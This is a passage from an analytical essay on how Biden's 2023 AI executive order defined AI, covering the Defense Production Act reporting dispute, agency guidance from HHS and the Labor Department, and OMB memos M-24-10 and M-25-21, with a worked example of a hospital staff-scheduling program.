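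### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Chilson's main legal objection was that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the model and cluster reports. He argued that Congress wrote the Act to speed up defence production in emergencies, typically by putting government orders first or paying for new factories, and not for "ongoing" supervision of an industry. The most relevant provision, section 705, usually supports studies of whether industry can meet national defence needs. Chilson thought the order did nothing to expand supply and might reduce it by burdening companies that trained larger models.

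He also argued that a general reference to the Act could not replace legislation, especially while Congress was considering dozens of AI bills. He saw no emergency because AI had developed over decades and American companies led the field. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Huddleston likewise told lawmakers that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power from Congress.

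The Commerce Department set out its case six months later, in the proposed reporting rule. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industry's capacity to support national defence. The passage the department quotes does not mention an emergency. The department argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

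This answers a good part of Chilson's objection, because the government can reasonably study an important defence supplier before any shortage occurs. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, because those tests concern public safety more than supply. The department replied that the defence industry had to prepare for such misuse, but by that reasoning almost any danger could justify a survey.

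Other lawyers saw the Act as a serious source of power over AI. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) listed it among the "particularly promising" laws for that purpose. An analysis on both Lawfare and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), written after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, points out that Biden had relied on the Act's information-gathering power, and treats its core power to compel companies as a far greater step. The cloud duties were less of a problem because they rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which earlier presidents had also used against malicious cyber activity, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) noted.

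None of this depends on how the order defines AI. If Biden had limited the term to neural networks with tens of billions of parameters, essentially the same developers would have had to file the same reports, and all of Chilson's arguments about the Act would still apply. If a court had upheld the reports, the definition would have been just as broad. The definition would have mattered to the legal argument only if Biden had demanded reports from everyone who made "AI", because a defence survey of spreadsheet users is much harder to justify than one of 15 technology companies.

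In his testimony, Chilson objected to the definition under its own heading and described the burdens he linked to it as "separate from the already-discussed mandates in Section 4.2".

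## What agencies were told to do, and how they defined AI

The burdens Chilson had in mind came from the rest of the order, where Biden instructed agencies and mostly wrote "AI" without any threshold. These instructions could cover an ordinary program that met the statutory definition. Whether that burdened anyone depended on what the agency produced, whom the resulting document or rule bound, and whether the agency kept the order's definition.

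### Counting the instructions

Of Chilson's 136 deliverables, 60 are reports, guidance documents and proposed regulations, and the other 76 are projects, processes, plans, events and similar items. In a Congressional Research Service report, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions by over 50 federal bodies. Their total is probably lower because they left out tasks without a clear deliverable, such as those Biden only encouraged independent regulators to take on.

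| Subject | Requirements | Federal bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 27 | Over 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | 10 |
| Workers | 4 | 2 |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 6 | 9 |
| The government's own use of AI | 29 | 40 |

The largest group of requirements concerns the government's own use of AI, where Chilson thought the order had its strongest legal basis. The reporting and cloud duties of section 4.2 make up only four of the 27 safety requirements. Some of the others did not depend on how AI was defined. For example, agencies had to make federally funded life scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, whatever software the scientists used.

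The definition could have mattered a good deal for one safety requirement. The Department of Homeland Security had to write AI guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, and White House officials then had to take steps to make them mandatory. A power grid has many automatic controls that make decisions without learning anything, so a mandate that used the broad reading of "AI" could have covered a lot of old equipment. Harris and Jaikaran give 23 December 2024 as the deadline for those steps, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

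### Health software

Section 8(b)(ii) gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) 180 days to direct the department to develop a strategy for judging the quality of "AI-enabled technologies" in its sector. The strategy had to include a policy on AI assurance and cover what regulators would need to assess products before sale and oversee them afterwards.

Chilson told Congress that this passage directed the Secretary to establish quality assurance programmes for software. His quotation began at the word "determine" and left out the instruction to develop a strategy. A strategy places no duty on a software company. Chilson drew modest advice from the passage, saying that every healthcare software provider ought to follow developments and make sure HHS heard its views.

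He was right that the wording was broad. The order did not define "AI-enabled", so on the broad reading the term covers a pharmacy program that checks prescriptions against a fixed list of dangerous combinations. But HHS could turn its strategy into requirements only by using powers Congress had given it, which have their own limits. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, can require a review before sale for a program that counts as a medical device, whether or not it is AI.

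The order also required HHS to set up a task force to write a strategic plan, "possibly including regulatory action". This plan was the more likely route to new rules, but the task force's deadline was around January 2025, the month the order was revoked.

The definition of AI made no difference in another provision on HHS, which required the department to publish a plan for how states use "automated or algorithmic systems" to run public benefits. Biden used similar words when he told the Department of Agriculture to issue guidance on food and other benefits, and the housing department to issue guidance on screening tenants. A program that applies hand-written eligibility rules is an automated system, so these provisions would cover it however carefully the order defined AI.

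### Employers' software

The order required the Department of Labor to publish best practices for employers that use AI, explain how wage law applies when employers use AI to monitor or assist staff, and advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with "AI and other technology-based hiring systems".

The department's advice on wages came out on 29 April 2024. Looman (2024), the head of its Wage and Hour Division, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* to explain to field staff how existing law applied. According to JD Supra's *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords*, a legal commentary, the bulletin dealt with systems that schedule staff, record their hours, track their location and calculate their pay. LexBlog quotes the bulletin's statement that the principles apply "regardless of the exact AI or other technologies used". Employers therefore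 had to pay people for the hours they worked whether or not their software counted as AI.

The U.S. Department of Labor published the best practices as *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*. The law firm Proskauer, in *DOL Outlines Best Practices for Employers Using AI*, lists eight principles and notes that they lack the force of law. The one the department called its "North Star" encourages employers to seek workers' views when designing, buying and using AI systems. Chilson had warned that, given the broad definition, this project "could impact every U.S. employer", but employers were free to ignore the advice. Biden did tell other agencies to consider encouraging the practices in their programmes, which might have led firms that depend on federal money to take them more seriously.

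### The memo on the government's own AI

A week after Chilson testified, Young (2024), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued a memo that did impose binding requirements on federal agencies' everyday uses of AI. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is usually known by its number, M-24-10.

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a plan for complying. Most agencies also had to list their uses of AI every year. The strictest rules applied to AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its purpose, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions and have it reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it. It then had to monitor the system,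 repeat the review at least once a year and train the system's operators. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though OMB could grant extensions and a chief AI officer could waive individual requirements.

These were real duties with no threshold of computing power, so a loose definition could have done the kind of harm the critics feared, at least to agencies. But Young did not use the order's definition. She took one from section 238(g) of the defence act for the 2019 financial year, which Congress passed in 2018. It is a list of five kinds of system:

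- systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
- systems designed to think or act like a human
- sets of techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task
- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals

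On its own, this list is no narrower than the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). An automatic toilet flusher arguably works in unpredictable circumstances without human oversight, so it might count as AI under the first item.

Young therefore added instructions for reading the list. One excludes any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as robotic process automation, which is software that repeats routine office steps like copying data between forms. That rules out the flusher and a spreadsheet that applies a selling rule its owner typed in. Under another, a lack of technical complexity doesn't disqualify a system, so a spreadsheet that fits a line to past prices would probably count if an agency used one. The memo sorts these programs by whether they learn anything from data, much as the narrow reading of 9401(3) does.

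Young also applied the rules only to the part of a system that uses AI, whereas Biden's order counted a whole program as an "AI system" if any component used AI.

OMB explained its choice of definition in a response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). One commenter said the draft's definition was too narrow and inconsistent with the order's. OMB answered that the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required the memo, uses the 2018 definition. Congress had enacted that statute and the National AI Initiative Act within a week of each other, with different definitions of AI. Other commenters asked OMB to add automated decision-making systems, but it refused because such systems do not always use AI. OMB therefore chose the definition for legal consistency, and nothing in its response suggests that it was answering Sinofsky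 or Chilson. The exclusion of hand-written rules still addressed most of their complaint.

The memo covered agencies' own AI, including what they bought, and expressly left out rules about anyone else's, so it did not regulate private companies. It affected vendors indirectly, because Young advised agencies to obtain documentation on the data, capabilities and limits of AI products. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the order's definition in its two proposed rules, as Chilson had feared agencies would. OMB did not use that definition in the memo, which applied to far more everyday software than those rules did.

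### What the 2025 memo kept

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. According to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), Trump had ordered the revision in January to bring the memo into line with his policy of American dominance in AI. The new memo, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), tells agencies to cut bureaucracy and adopt AI faster. But it keeps the 2018 definition, the exclusion of systems that only follow human-written rules, and the statement that no system is too simple to qualify as AI.

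According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the main change was to merge the two categories of risky AI into one, called "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test such systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them. Friedler (2026) treats the two memos together as concrete protections for civil rights, rooted in earlier work on the harms of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still uses the new category and requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

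M-25-21 also defines "AI system", using a definition from a 2022 statute that excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Under Biden's order, a word processor with a trained grammar checker was an AI system. The exclusion may have little effect, because the memo's requirements mostly apply to "AI" rather than "AI systems". Congress had enacted this short exclusion for everyday products ten months before Biden signed his order, but his drafters did not use it.

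### A staff scheduling program

A simple program for scheduling hospital staff is AI under the broad reading of the order's definition but not under the narrow one. A manager types in rules, such as two senior nurses on every night shift and nobody on duty more than five days in a row, and the program fills in the week. Its decisions affect people, which is enough for the broad reading, but it doesn't build a model from data, which the narrow reading requires.

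If a private hospital uses the program, Looman's bulletin is relevant because it discusses automated scheduling. The hospital must pay nurses for all the hours they work, as it would have to if the manager had drawn up the schedule on paper. The department's best practices would encourage the hospital to consult the nurses. M-24-10 would not apply to the hospital.

If a federal veterans' hospital uses the same program, M-24-10 still imposes no requirements on it, because people wrote all the program's rules. If the vendor then adds a component that learns from past records to predict who will call in sick, that component is AI under the memo, whose list of uses presumed to affect people's rights includes "automated personnel management". The hospital's department would have to assess and test the component, unless its chief AI officer found, after a documented risk assessment, that the predictions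 were not a principal basis for decisions about staff. M-25-21 would probably lead to much the same result, since its list covers the terms and conditions of federal employment.

None of these outcomes depends on whether the original program meets 9401(3). The private hospital's duties come from wage law, and the federal hospital's come from a memo that defines AI differently.

### How guidance could acquire force

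Chilson expected this kind of answer. He told the subcommittee that industry would be wrong to ignore documents because they were not mandatory, and he described several ways they could become mandatory in practice.

Two of them involved the Federal Trade Commission. Biden only encouraged the FTC to consider steps, such as new rules, to keep the AI market competitive and protect consumers and workers. Chilson, who had worked there, thought the commission would usually act on encouragement from the president who nominated its members. He also said the FTC uses other agencies' guidance when it enforces the law. It can accuse a company of deception for falsely claiming to follow a standard. After a data breach, it often compares the company's security with published best practices to decide whether the company acted unfairly, and the resulting penalties and restrictions can be costly.

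His other routes were through the courts and Congress. A judge in a negligence case could use testing standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to decide what counts as reasonable care. Biden had also asked some agencies to propose legislation, which could turn advice into law.

The data security cases are good evidence that advice can become almost a requirement, but weaker evidence that the definition of AI would have mattered. A company that claims to follow a standard can be charged with deception based on what it claimed, while a charge of unfairness depends on harm to consumers. The FTC's governing statute covers unfair and deceptive practices of every kind, so the commission could pursue the seller of a fraudulent stock spreadsheet as easily before the order as after it.

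The negligence argument comes closer to showing that the definition could do harm. If a NIST standard applied to everything the order defined as AI, someone injured by a faulty rule-based program could argue that its maker should have followed the standard. But the order gave NIST a narrower focus. It told the agency to write companion documents on generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and red-teaming guidelines for developers of AI, "especially of dual-use foundation models". A court would therefore have little reason to hold the maker of a payroll program to guidelines on testing chatbots for dangerous capabilities.

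Section 13 of the order provides a more general but only partial reply. It says the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a customer could not sue a software company for breaching it. But a negligence claim rests on ordinary tort law, and section 13 does not stop a judge from considering a federal standard as evidence of good practice. The section's requirement that agencies act "consistent with applicable law" is a stronger limit, because an agency cannot create a duty for software companies by publishing advice. It needs authority from Congress and usually has to propose a rule and take comments on it, which gives companies a chance to challenge the definition.

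Chilson gave no example of a company that had changed, delayed or withdrawn an ordinary program because of the order. He testified less than five months after Biden signed it, when many of the documents were still unwritten, so he could hardly have had one. The order lasted only another ten months, and lawsuits and FTC cases often take years. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that the definition was harmless. Some costs would also leave no public trace, such as a small firm's legal fees for confirming that it didn't have to do anything.

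His argument is strongest as a point about uncertainty. A company that read the definition broadly could not know in 2023 which agencies would narrow it, and OMB's exclusion of hand-written rules did not help a company that sold only to private customers. This was a real burden, but a much smaller one than the regulation of software in general that he warned of.

### The revocation and the later orders

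Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings points out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of those actions. M-24-10 stayed in place until OMB replaced it in April. The U.S. Department of Labor's press release for its best practices, *Department of Labor releases AI Best Practices roadmap for developers, employers*, now carries a notice that such releases may not reflect current policy.

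Order 14179 kept the statutory definition, and Trump used it again in April 2025 in an order on teaching schoolchildren about AI.

The critics of Biden's definition apparently did not renew their objection when Order 14179 was issued. This is consistent with how Sinofsky and Chilson tolerated the same wording in the 2020 Act, because Order 14179 directed officials to review old policies and write a new plan, and required nothing of software companies.

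Trump wanted less regulation of AI but kept the wording, which is good evidence that it was not meant to extend Biden's regulation to all software. His reuse is poor evidence that the wording is precise, because an order that mainly reviews earlier policies has little need for an exact definition. When his budget office had to decide which programs agencies must test, it returned to the 2018 definition and kept the exclusion for rules that people write by hand.
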